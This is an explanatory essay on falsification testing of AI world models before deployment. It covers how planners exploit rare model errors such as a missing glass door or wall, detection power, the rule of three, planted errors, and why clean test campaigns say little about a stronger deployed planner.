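# Can Testing a World Model Before Deployment Match the Reach of a Stronger Planner?

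## What are a world model, a planner and a falsifier?

A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. Engineers write some world models by hand, as equations or program code, and train others on recorded experience. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use them to compare courses of action before taking any. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the general form. The model builds an internal state from the history of observations and past actions. It uses that state and a candidate action to produce a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation, and quantities such as reward and safety cost. To predict the results of a sequence of actions, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

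The planner searches those predicted futures for actions that should go well. One common planner, the cross-entropy method, works by repeated sampling. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines a version that draws 300 random action sequences and uses the model to predict where each would end. The planner scores each sequence by how far its predicted end lies from the goal, keeps the 30 closest, shifts its sampling towards them and draws another 300. After 30 rounds, it has scored 9,000 candidates without trying any in the real world, and it returns the average of its final sampling distribution.

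Some AI safety proposals rely more heavily on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, with three components. The world model is here a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Depending on the verifier, the certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of a violation. Much of the appeal is that the AI system itself can stay a black box.

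A warehouse robot, for example, carries boxes from a loading bay to a packing area. Its world model consists of a floor map and a rule that predicts the robot's next position, to within 5 centimetres, from its current position and a wheel command. The specification requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from every obstacle. The planner finds a 60-metre route around a partition and a 15-metre route through a wide opening in it, and picks the shorter one. The verifier steps through this route, allowing for the 5-centimetre error at each step, and confirms that the robot never comes within half a metre of anything on the map. However, the map omits a glass door in the opening.

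The example is invented, but real robots have this weakness. Mobile robots commonly map their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by laser. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that the laser light may pass through glass, bounce away or return only weakly, so the map misses the surface. *TOPGN* (2024) presents a method for detecting transparent obstacles, but lists thin and sharply shaped ones among its failure cases and notes that a robot could get stuck or collide there.

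### Why a correct proof can end in a collision

The warehouse verifier correctly proved that the route is safe in the model. But people in the warehouse care whether the route is safe on the actual floor, and concluding that also requires the model to be right about everything along the route that the specification depends on. Checking the proof more carefully does not test that premise, so it would not reveal the missing door.

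Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in their definition, which requires the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, and to overstate them where feasible. The warehouse map fails this requirement. They also respond to the complaint that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and nobody had listed "there are no glass doors" as an assumption to check.

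Dalrymple and colleagues give a safety bound for plans made with a model that is sometimes wrong. If the model errs with probability at most *ε* on each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan of *n* steps is safe in the model, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With one error in a thousand steps, the bound is about 90% for a 100-step plan and about 37% for a 1,000-step plan. The bound is pessimistic, since many errors do no harm. The harder problem is establishing *ε*, which depends on which steps the system takes. If a map is wrong only at one door, *ε* is zero for a robot that never goes there, but a robot that drives up to the door is certain to encounter the error.

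Leaving details out of a world model is not harmful in itself. A map that omits the floor's colour still works for avoiding collisions, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the setting. The errors that matter here are wrong predictions about something the specification depends on.

Planning makes such errors more likely to show up than their rarity would suggest. As Tian and colleagues point out, a plan may score well because it is good or because the model has overestimated it, and a planner that keeps the highest-scoring candidates keeps both kinds. The planner chose the 15-metre route because the door was missing from the map. Exploitation means that a planner chooses an action because the world model wrongly predicts that it will go well. It requires no intent, since ranking plans by predicted score is enough.

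Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, built what is essentially a simple version of the glass door. A simulated cart moves along a line, with a reward of 0.3 at the left end and 1.0 behind a wall at the right end. The faulty model is the correct program with the wall's rule deleted, so its predictions are exactly right on every run in which the cart never touches the wall. A planner with the correct model drives the cart left and collects the smaller reward. With the faulty model, it drives the cart right, where the cart spends the episode pressed against the wall.

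Good average accuracy gives little protection against this. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions, as a planner does every time it acts.

### How falsification works

Falsification is the search for a model's errors before anyone relies on it, and a falsifier is the procedure or team that does the searching. The method comes from the testing of cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and aircraft in which software controls physical parts. In that field, a specification defines the desired behaviour, and any violation of it counts as a failure (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) adds that high-fidelity simulation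 takes a lot of computation, so a falsifier should find a violating run with as little simulation as possible.

There the usual suspect is a controller, and the test is whether it breaks a rule. With a world model under test, the falsifier needs to know whether the prediction differs from what happens. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) showed how to treat this as a falsification problem too. It runs a model and its implementation from the same starting conditions on the same inputs, and searches for a case in which their outputs differ significantly. Applied to a world model, the loop goes like this:

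1. Choose an input from an agreed set of allowed ones, typically a starting situation and a sequence of actions.
2. Run the world model on it and record the prediction.
3. Run the reference on the same input and record the outcome. The reference is whatever the predictions have to match: the real system, logged data or a more trusted simulator.
4. Measure the mismatch, for instance the distance between the predicted and the actual final position.
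5. If the mismatch exceeds a tolerance that the testers set beforehand, record a counterexample. Otherwise choose another input, preferably one where the mismatch looks likely to be larger, and continue until the budget runs out.

In the warehouse, one such input is "start at the loading bay and drive 15 metres through the opening". The model predicts that the robot will end up in the packing area, but in the reference it stops after 9 metres. This 6-metre mismatch gives the falsifier a counterexample.

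Falsifiers differ mostly in how they pick the next input. Random sampling draws each input independently of earlier results. It is easy to run and analyse, but most of the inputs it tests are ordinary cases.

Guided optimisation uses a robustness score, which measures how close a run came to violating a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The score is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. Full throttle that eases off just before the 20 seconds end gives a peak of 119.6 and a score of about +0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a score of −0.21, which is a violation. The score lets the search move towards inputs that come closer to a violation, while a pass or fail result would treat the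 near miss the same as a parked car. The basic algorithm in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) starts from random inputs, then looks for lower scores until one is negative or time runs out. For a world model, the score can be the tolerance minus the mismatch.

This kind of guidance needs a score that changes as the search gets closer to a failure. In the cart example, the mismatch is exactly zero on every run that stops short of the wall and jumps when a run reaches it, so a score that measures only the mismatch can't guide the search toward the wall. The same is true of the glass door.

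Learned search uses earlier experience of what tends to fail. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a language model propose each test after seeing the names of the inputs and outputs and the results so far. On 14 of 21 benchmark specifications, this method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools. On six it typically found a violation at the first attempt, which a numerical optimiser with no prior information could hardly do. Zou's distinction between prediction and intervention also matters here, because a falsifier that acts can reach situations that passive data never covered. *PROWL* (2026) applies that idea directly to world models. It uses a policy, a learned rule for choosing actions, to steer into situations where the world model predicts badly, and then retrains the model on them. A penalty keeps the policy close to ordinary behaviour, because loosely constrained searches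 found cases the model could not usefully learn from.

How much the choice of search method matters depends on the problem. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the full loop on learned world models, measuring their errors against the simulated environment. For a block-pushing task, they listed 12,016 permitted set-ups and allowed each search 64 tests. Random sampling found a set-up where the model's error exceeded a fixed threshold in 10.9% of searches. A standard optimiser, which tests next wherever its running estimate of the error is high or very uncertain, succeeded in 40.6%, and the team's own method in 54.7%. The difference between the last two could be chance (p = 0.061). On Atari games, where the inputs were short sequences of actions, random sampling or the standard optimiser did best, ahead of the team's more elaborate method.

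### Why the falsifier needs a reference

Running the reference is often the step that takes the most resources, but it is needed to catch the error on the blocked route. The model predicts that the robot will arrive, just as it does for an open route, so nothing in the prediction shows that it is wrong. Tian and colleagues found that scores computed from a model's own predictions did not reliably separate plans that fail from plans that succeed.

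A falsifier can still use a substitute that takes less compute to run to decide where to look. The method in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) searches for violations in a neural network that stands in for the system. It then replays each violation on the actual system model, discards those that do not reproduce, and searches again.

The reference can be wrong too. If the trusted simulator takes its floor plan from the same laser scans as the robot's map, both lack the door, so the mismatch is zero and the route passes. Logged data help only if some logged run went through the opening while the door was shut. Driving the route in the real warehouse would reveal the error, but the robot would hit the glass. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that models used to evaluate other systems provide useful evidence only if they are sufficiently independent of those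 systems and cover the conditions in which those systems will operate.

### Model errors and planner failures

A robot can crash even when its world model's predictions are adequate. It may hit a door that is on its map because the cost formula barely penalises contact, or because the brakes respond late. The planner may also have searched too briefly to find the long way round, and returned a plan that the model itself predicts will end in a collision. Wang and colleagues separate these causes from errors in the predicted dynamics, so that nobody blames the model for such crashes.

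One way to check whether the world model caused a failure is to give the same planner the true dynamics and run it again, as Aguilar Martín does to obtain a benchmark for the cart. If the robot now takes the 60-metre route, the model was at fault, but if it still hits the door, the fault lies elsewhere. The test needs a reference model accurate enough to plan with, which is seldom available in a real warehouse.

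Exploitation involves both the world model and the planner, since a wrong prediction does damage only when it changes what the planner does. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it alters a safety-relevant choice, such as which plan ranks safest, and they stress that this depends on the planner and the candidates it considers. A planner that picks only among routes the staff have already driven may never reach the glass door. If the planner instead considers every path on the map, the same error in the same model leads to a collision.

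A falsifier therefore has to look for errors that will matter to a planner it may never have seen. It works before deployment, with one test budget and one way of choosing actions, and each test requires a run of the reference. The planner works after deployment and needs only queries to the model. In Tian and colleagues' set-up it evaluates 9,000 candidates for a single plan, while the falsifier in Shi and colleagues' set-up uses 64 tests for a whole search. These are different experiments, so the ratio is only illustrative, but querying the model generally takes fewer resources than running the reference. The planner also looks in different places from the falsifier. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a companion paper on games, describes how checks by random play concentrate on common, early positions, while a competent planner heads for rare, deep ones.

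Suppose a falsifier finds no error in a campaign, meaning one full run with a stated method, budget and set of allowed inputs. How much confidence does that justify in the world model once it is used by a planner that searches harder than the falsifier did, or chooses different actions?

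## What does a search that found no errors show?

One counterexample, such as the warehouse robot's blocked drive, is enough to refute a world model, however accurate the model is elsewhere. A search that found no errors is much weaker evidence, because the model may still have errors that none of the tests hit.

Fuzzing tests a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to say that fuzzing can show that vulnerabilities are present but not that they are absent. Formal tools can have the same weakness. A model checker examines every path through a graph of possible states, but if the graph was built from logged runs, it may lack the step where a violation happens, and the checker would then report no violation.

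A search that finds no errors therefore supports the model only to the extent that it would have found an error if one existed. The probability that it would have is called its detection power, and in practice people often guess at it. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

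### What independent random tests can establish

Detection power is easiest to calculate when the falsifier draws each test independently from the same distribution. If a single test finds an error with probability *r*, then *N* tests all miss with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ, and the detection power is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

Suppose the warehouse falsifier draws 10,000 random routes. If one route in 5,000 passes through the opening with the glass door, the chance that all 10,000 miss it is about 14%, which gives a detection power of 86%. If only one route in 100,000 passes through it, the chance of missing it is about 90%. When the search misses the opening, the tester sees the same clean result in both cases.

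Since the tester doesn't know *r*, the useful question is how large *r* could be before a clean campaign would be surprising. The convention is to call a result surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening:

1. Set (1 − *r*)ᴺ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: *N* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so *r* is about 3/*N*.

If *N* independent tests find no error, the error rate is at most about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests with no errors, the limit is 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*N*.

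"95% confidence" here means that if the true rate were above 0.0003, fewer than 5% of such campaigns would find no errors. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.0003, because that probability also depends on how plausible different rates were before testing.

Böhme takes from John Rushby an old objection to extrapolating from software tests at all. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour varies smoothly between them. Software can behave correctly on one input and fail on its neighbour, so a passed test is little evidence about nearby inputs. The rule of three still holds because it does not depend on predicting the result for any particular untested input. It only limits how often random draws would hit an error, so it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way. This becomes a serious restriction once a planner is choosing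 the actions.

Even random tests may not be independent. If the robot's battery runs down during the day, or one test leaves a pallet in the aisle, later results depend on earlier ones. Böhme's remedy is to restore the same state before every test, which is practical for software in a virtual machine but much harder on a warehouse floor.

### How many clean tests a strong claim needs

The safety bound from Dalrymple and colleagues requires a value for *ε*, the probability that the model errs on a step, and the rule of three can supply one. If 10,000 independent one-step tests find no errors, and they sample steps the way the plan does, then *ε* is at most about 0.0003 and the bound for a 1,000-step plan is about 74%. Raising the bound to 99% requires an *ε* of about 0.00001, and therefore about 300,000 tests without an error.

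Supporting a claim that errors occur at most once in a billion tests takes about 3 billion tests without an error. If each test is a one-minute drive, a single robot would need about 5,700 years to complete them.

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this limit for aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A single copy failing at that rate would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little data for a firm estimate.

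They found that enough testing is practical in one case, when a system rarely receives inputs and each test is quick. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need about 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. Flight control receives ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't fit this case. A planner that makes a few large decisions a year would be a better candidate, if the reference can evaluate each decision quickly.

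Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by a different calculation. They assumed no prior knowledge of the failure rate. Under that assumption, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

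Such extreme reliability can be necessary. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Faster computers have relaxed the limit somewhat. A simulator that runs a thousand warehouse drives a second would get through 3 billion in 35 days. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that much longer test runs have become feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the results are trustworthy. For a world model, that means doubt about the reference. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator is missing the same door as the robot's map, running the simulator for longer does not reduce that chance.

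They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The claims that testing can support depend on the system, the amount of testing possible and the required confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that the calculation is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testing can be practical when the claim is modest. In the early 1990s, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, and supporting a claim at that level takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

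### From a clean campaign to the probability of an error

Someone deciding whether to rely on a world model usually wants to know how likely it is that the model still contains an error. Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds. Let *d* be the campaign's detection power, and suppose that the campaign never raises a false alarm. A model without errors then always produces a clean campaign, and a model with an error produces one with probability 1 − *d*. So:

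odds of an error after a clean campaign = odds before × (1 − *d*)

If the probability of an error is 50% before testing, a clean campaign of power 0.9 lowers it to about 9% (odds of 0.1 to 1). A clean campaign of power 0.2 lowers it only to about 44% (odds of 0.8 to 1). The table gives the probability that an error remains after a clean campaign, for three starting probabilities.

| Probability of an error before testing | Power 0.2 | Power 0.9 | Power 0.99 |
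|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% | 8% |

The starting probability of an error matters as much as the search's power, and a low one is hard to justify. One possible basis is the team's track record. According to Littlewood and Strigini, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no other information, the expected probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A team whose last ten world models all proved correct could therefore claim about a 92% chance that the next one is correct. Even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure resemblance for software.

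A single figure for detection power also does not show differences between errors. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model contains an error, and that the error is equally likely to be an easy one, which the campaign finds with probability 0.99, or a hard one, which it finds with probability 0.1. After a clean campaign, the probability of an error falls to 31%. The easy error accounts for about a third of a percentage point of that, and the hard error accounts for the rest. Testing removes the errors that the falsifier is good at finding, so the remaining errors are mostly ones it is bad at finding. There can be many of these. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

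### Does severity add anything?

*Severe Testing*, by the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), explains evidence without using prior probabilities. Data support a claim only if the claim fits the data and the test had a high probability of producing a worse fit if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed.

When a campaign of *N* tests finds no errors, the severity for the claim that the error rate is below *r* is the probability that the campaign would have found at least one error if the rate were exactly *r*. This probability is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which is also the campaign's detection power at that rate. After 10,000 clean tests, the severity is 0.95 for the claim that the rate is below 0.0003, the bound given by the rule of three. It falls to 0.63 for a rate below 0.0001 and to less than 0.1 for a rate below 0.00001.

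Mayo criticizes one Bayesian method, the Bayes factor test, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Its defenders, including Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, accept that the Bayes factor doesn't depend on how severely a hypothesis was tested. Mayo objects that it can therefore indicate strong evidence for a claim that nobody has seriously tried to refute.

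This objection has little force against the calculation above. The Bayes factor for a campaign that finds no errors is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the campaign's detection power, so a weak campaign counts for little. But two of Mayo's complaints do identify ways the calculation can go wrong.

Mayo uses an example from her opponents to show how the choice of alternatives can mislead. Someone sees a white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The sighting rules out the second claim, so the comparison overwhelmingly favours the first, but it barely tests 90% against 30% or 60%. The same problem can arise with a falsifier. A campaign might have a power of 0.99 against a model that is 20 centimetres out everywhere and almost none against a missing door. Quoting 0.99 would be very misleading about the model as a whole, even though the figure is accurate for the first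 kind of error. Mayo accepts that this is a problem for Bayes factor tests and not for Bayesian inference in general, since a Bayesian can include the missing door among the possibilities.

The other complaint concerns choices that testers make after seeing the results. Suppose a team sets a tolerance of 5 centimetres, finds mismatches of up to 12, raises the tolerance to 20 and reports that it found no errors. The report has no severity, because the team could have raised the tolerance above whatever mismatch it found. A Bayesian who knows what happened will also give the report no weight, but one who takes *d* from the original test plan will be misled.

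So severity adds no new number in this setting, but it is a useful check on whether the procedure could have produced any other result. It can't replace the prior probability. A campaign of power 0.9 has the same severity whether the model began with a 10% or a 90% chance of containing an error, but after a search that finds no errors, the remaining chance is 1% in the first case and 47% in the second. Mayo intends severity to measure how well someone has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and a decision about deployment depends on both. Because people will disagree about the prior, it makes sense for testers to publish the detection power, with the errors it refers to, and let readers apply their own prior.

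### Why an optimising search has no simple *N*

The formula (1 − *r*)ᴺ assumes that every test has the same chance of finding an error, whatever the other tests found. A guided falsifier breaks this assumption because it uses earlier scores to choose the next input. If the scores look promising near one shelf, it may use 9,000 of its 10,000 tests on slight variations of a route past that shelf. Treating all 10,000 tests as independent would greatly overstate what the search has shown about the rest of the warehouse.

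The dependence can also help the falsifier. When the mismatch grows steadily as the search approaches an error, a guided falsifier may find in 50 steps an error that a million random samples would miss. If such a search finds no errors, 3/*N* understates the strength of the evidence. The number of tests alone therefore doesn't determine how strong the evidence is.

The rule of three can still be applied to independent restarts of the search. Suppose the falsifier makes 50 runs of 200 tests, each from its own random starting point, and none finds an error. With *N* = 50, the rule puts the probability that a run finds an error at no more than about 6%. But this is the success rate of the search, which can be close to zero even when the model has a serious error. In Aguilar Martín's cart example, where the mismatch gives a search no guidance towards the wall, 50 runs without an error would be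 unsurprising.

The power of such a search therefore has to be measured by experiment. On the block-pushing task from Shi and colleagues, for example, random sampling succeeded in 10.9% of searches and their own method in 54.7%. If every search had a large error to find, these rates are the two methods' detection power. With a 50% prior probability of an error, a single search that found nothing would then leave a 47% probability of an error for random sampling and 31% for their method. These figures apply to that task and threshold. They also depend on the models having errors that the searches could find, and a team whose searches found no errors doesn't know whether this is true of its own model.

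### Measuring detection power with planted errors

One solution is to put errors in deliberately and see whether the campaign finds them. Software testers do this with mutants, copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate change. For a world model, the procedure could be:

1. Copy the model and change one thing, such as deleting a wall, moving a shelf by 20 centimetres or reducing the friction on a ramp.
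2. Check that the altered copy now differs from the reference by more than the tolerance on at least one allowed input.
3. Run the complete campaign on the copy, with the usual method and budget, without telling the falsifying team what changed.
4. Repeat with many different changes. The fraction of them that the campaign catches is an estimate of its detection power.

Each complete campaign counts as one trial, so it doesn't matter that the tests within it depend on each other. The reference stays the same, so a random falsifier can reuse the reference's recorded outcomes and rerun only the altered model. A guided falsifier will choose different inputs for each altered copy, so it needs new reference runs. Planting several errors in one copy takes fewer runs, but the search may concentrate on the easiest error and miss others that it would have found if each had been planted alone.

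Planting only a few errors gives an imprecise estimate of the campaign's power. If the campaign catches 18 out of 20, the best estimate of its power is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. With even odds beforehand, the probability that an error remains after a clean campaign could then be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. The rule of three applies to planted errors too, so a campaign that catches all 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of errors like these. Showing a power of at least 0.99 takes about 300 planted errors with no misses.

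Planted errors are a good way to expose a campaign that doesn't work at all, for instance because the tolerance is too loose or the software compares the wrong quantities. They are also a fair way to compare two falsifiers or to find out whether doubling the budget helps. And they measure a campaign's power to detect errors of similar size, location and rarity.

Planted errors are much less useful for judging whether a search would find errors that nobody thought of. A team that overlooked glass doors when it built the warehouse map is unlikely to plant a missing glass door as a test. Comparing the model with the reference can always reveal a planted error, because the tester changes only the model. A real error may be in both, and a search that catches every planted error will still miss it. Deleting a rule from a program also creates a sharp, local error, while a learned model, such as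 a neural network trained on too little data, may be slightly wrong over a wide area. Catching one kind of error is poor evidence that a search would catch the other.

The estimate can also be too low. Böhme notes that some mutants are impossible to catch, typically because the change doesn't affect what the program does. Step 2 removes planted errors like that, but it may leave some that affect nothing the safety specification depends on. Missing those lowers the estimate but does no harm.

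Two precautions make the measurement more credible. Someone outside the falsifying team should choose the errors and change them each time, since a team that tunes its search on a fixed set will get better at finding those particular errors. Some should also be copies of real errors that earlier campaigns missed and that were later found in use. This still favours errors that someone eventually noticed, but it at least includes some that got past a falsifier.

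## What if the deployed planner acts differently from the falsifier?

The rule of three bounds the error rate only for tests drawn the way the falsifier draws them, and a planner chooses its actions differently. Suppose one random warehouse route in 100,000 passes through the opening with the glass door. A falsifier that tries 10,000 random routes will probably find nothing, but the planner takes the route through that opening every time and hits the door.

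An action distribution describes how often a searcher or planner tries each action in each situation. In this example, the planner is 100,000 times as likely as the falsifier to choose the faulty route. Such ratios determine how much evidence a clean campaign provides about the planner.

### From the falsifier's error rate to the planner's

A course of action here means a starting situation together with a sequence of actions. It is faulty if the model's prediction for it is wrong by more than the tolerance. Let *F*(*τ*) be the probability that the falsifier tries the course *τ* on any one test, and *P*(*τ*) the probability that the planner takes it on any one use. Suppose that the planner is never more than *C* times as likely as the falsifier to try a course, so that *P*(*τ*) ≤ *C* × *F*(*τ*) for every *τ*. Then:

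1. The falsifier's error probability is the sum of *F*(*τ*) over all faulty courses.
2. The planner's error probability is the sum of *P*(*τ*) over the same courses.
3. Each term in the planner's sum is at most *C* times the matching term in the falsifier's, so the planner's error probability is at most *C* times the falsifier's.
4. If *N* independent tests find no error, the falsifier's error probability is at most 3/*N* with 95% confidence, so the planner's is at most 3*C*/*N*.

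In effect, *N* tests by the falsifier count as only *N*/*C* tests of the planner. With 10,000 clean tests and *C* = 5, the planner's error rate is at most 0.15%. With *C* = 100, the limit is 3%. Once *C* passes about 3,300, the limit exceeds 100%, so the campaign gives no information about the planner. *C* is at least 1 because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if the planner and the falsifier act identically.

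We don't need to know which courses are faulty to make this argument, but we do have to assume the worst case, that all the faults lie where the ratio is highest. That assumption would be far too pessimistic for many changes of conditions. If a robot moves to the night shift, driving some routes more often doesn't make them more likely to be faulty. The assumption is more realistic for a planner, because a planner favours the courses that the model rates too highly.

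If the planner uses an action that the falsifier never tries, *C* is infinite, however many tests the falsifier runs. For example, a falsifier that only drives forwards gives no evidence about reversing. A looser version of the bound still works if such actions are rare. For any cut-off *c*, the planner's error probability is at most 3*c*/*N*, plus the probability that it takes a course that it is more than *c* times as likely as the falsifier to take. If the planner reverses once in 1,000 uses, and is at most 10 times as likely as the falsifier to do anything else, 10,000 clean tests limit its error rate to 0.3% + 0.1% = 0.4%. This version doesn't help if the planner mostly does things the falsifier hardly ever tried.

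### Why the ratio explodes over long plans

Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose that at every step the falsifier chooses between two actions with equal probability, while the planner always picks the same one. The ratio is 2 per step, so over 20 steps *C* is 2²⁰, or about a million. A million clean tests then give an upper bound of about 3.1 on the planner's error probability, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Getting the bound down to 1% would take about 315 million clean tests. With ten actions to choose from at each step, *C* would be 10²⁰.

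Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It tries to learn a good policy from logged data without trying anything new, so it works only if the data cover what the policy would do. Researchers measure this coverage with a concentrability coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines it as the largest ratio of how often a policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there to how often that pair appears in the data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the amount of data sufficient to learn a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coefficient. If that coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee better results than the policy that collected the data.

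The concentrability coefficient compares single situations and actions, whereas *C* compares whole courses. Suppose the warehouse has 20 junctions in a row, and at each one the robot takes either the left or the right aisle, both of which lead to the next junction. A falsifier that tosses a coin at each junction passes through all 20 on every run, so the concentrability coefficient is only 2. If each prediction depends only on the current junction and aisle, and the falsifier checks every step, then the planner's chance of an error at any one junction is at most 2 × 3/*N*, which adds up to 120/*N* over the 20 junctions. A million clean runs therefore limit the planner's error probability to about 0.01%, whereas comparing whole courses gave no limit.

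This saving disappears when the effects of actions accumulate. If a vehicle has to accelerate in one direction for many steps to reach a distant place, the falsifier's random pushes mostly cancel out and it almost never gets there. The planner gets there every time, so the ratio for that place is large even when the ratio at each step is small.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when a method has to generalise between situations, a low coefficient doesn't guarantee that a manageable amount of data is enough to evaluate a policy. The bound for a clean campaign avoids this difficulty because it only limits how often errors occur and doesn't have to estimate how well the planner will do.

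### A planner that always finds the missing wall

Aguilar Martín's simulated cart shows how large the ratio can be in practice. The cart starts near position 0, with a small reward beginning at about −6 and a large one at about 12. There is a wall between the two rewards, but the faulty model lacks the rule for it.

The acceptance test serves as the falsifier. It makes 40 runs of 80 steps each, pushing the cart at random, and accepts the model if the model's predictions match the true dynamics at every step. The planner, by contrast, generates 200 candidate sequences of pushes at each step, uses the model to predict the result of each over the next 40 steps, and carries out the first push of the best one.

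Aguilar Martín moved the wall between positions 2 and 10, measured how often 30,000 random runs hit it, and ran the planner 20 times at each position. The third and fifth columns below follow from those measurements.

| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 random runs all miss it | Planner's runs that hit it | Planner's rate divided by random rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
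| 2 | 31.7% | under 0.001% | 20 of 20 | 3 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 20 of 20 | 7 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 20 of 20 | 23 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 20 of 20 | 88 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 20 of 20 | about 420 |

Moving the wall further away made it about 130 times rarer in random runs but made no difference to the planner. The last column gives the smallest possible value of *C*. With the wall at 8, *C* is at least 88, so the best upper limit that 40 clean runs can put on the planner's error probability is 6.6, and getting a limit below 1 would take more than 260 clean runs. Aguilar Martín also repeated the acceptance test 300 times, and with the wall at 8 it accepted the faulty model about two-thirds of the time.

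The cart stayed pinned at the wall because the planner replanned at every step with the same faulty model, which kept predicting that the cart would coast through. With the correct model, the planner earned an average total reward of 17.77 per episode. With the faulty model, it earned almost nothing when the wall was at positions up to 8, and 0.94 when the wall was at 10, close enough to the large reward for the cart to collect a little of it. In a rerun with 100 episodes and the wall at 8, the average loss was 17.72, essentially all the reward the planner could have earned.

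A stricter tolerance would not have helped. Aguilar Martín varied it from 0.3 down to one billionth, and the chance of catching the missing wall barely changed, because the model's predictions are wrong only at the wall, and by a lot there.

The experiment also tested how such a model might come about by having language models write the cart's world model as a program, from an incomplete description of the physics and 40 random runs. In all 20 separate samples in which no run touched the wall, the program lacked the wall, passed the test and left the planner pinned. When the runs included contact with a simple barrier, the two GPT-5 models worked out the missing rule in 105 of 111 attempts. They failed to do so in all 156 attempts with a two-dimensional obstacle, but the test rejected almost all of those programs.

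The harm also depends on the planner. Aguilar Martín tried a second planner that used the cross-entropy method, and its loss from the same missing wall was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It rarely evaluated plans that crossed the wall. He doesn't count this as safety, because a planner that misses false rewards can also miss real ones.

The companion paper on games measured the same mismatch for a different kind of rule. In one small chess-like game, a tiebreak rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. Aguilar Martín gave a planner a model without this rule, and the planner won 40% of its games against an opponent with the correct model, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct model. The faulty model was still correct on more than 98% of the positions that the planner's search visited.

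### Why abrupt rules are harder to check than smooth ones

The bound does not apply to cases the falsifier never tests, so any assurance there has to come from an assumption about how those cases relate to the tested ones. A natural assumption is smoothness, meaning that the true outcome and the model's prediction both change gradually with the input. Points near a large error should then have large errors too.

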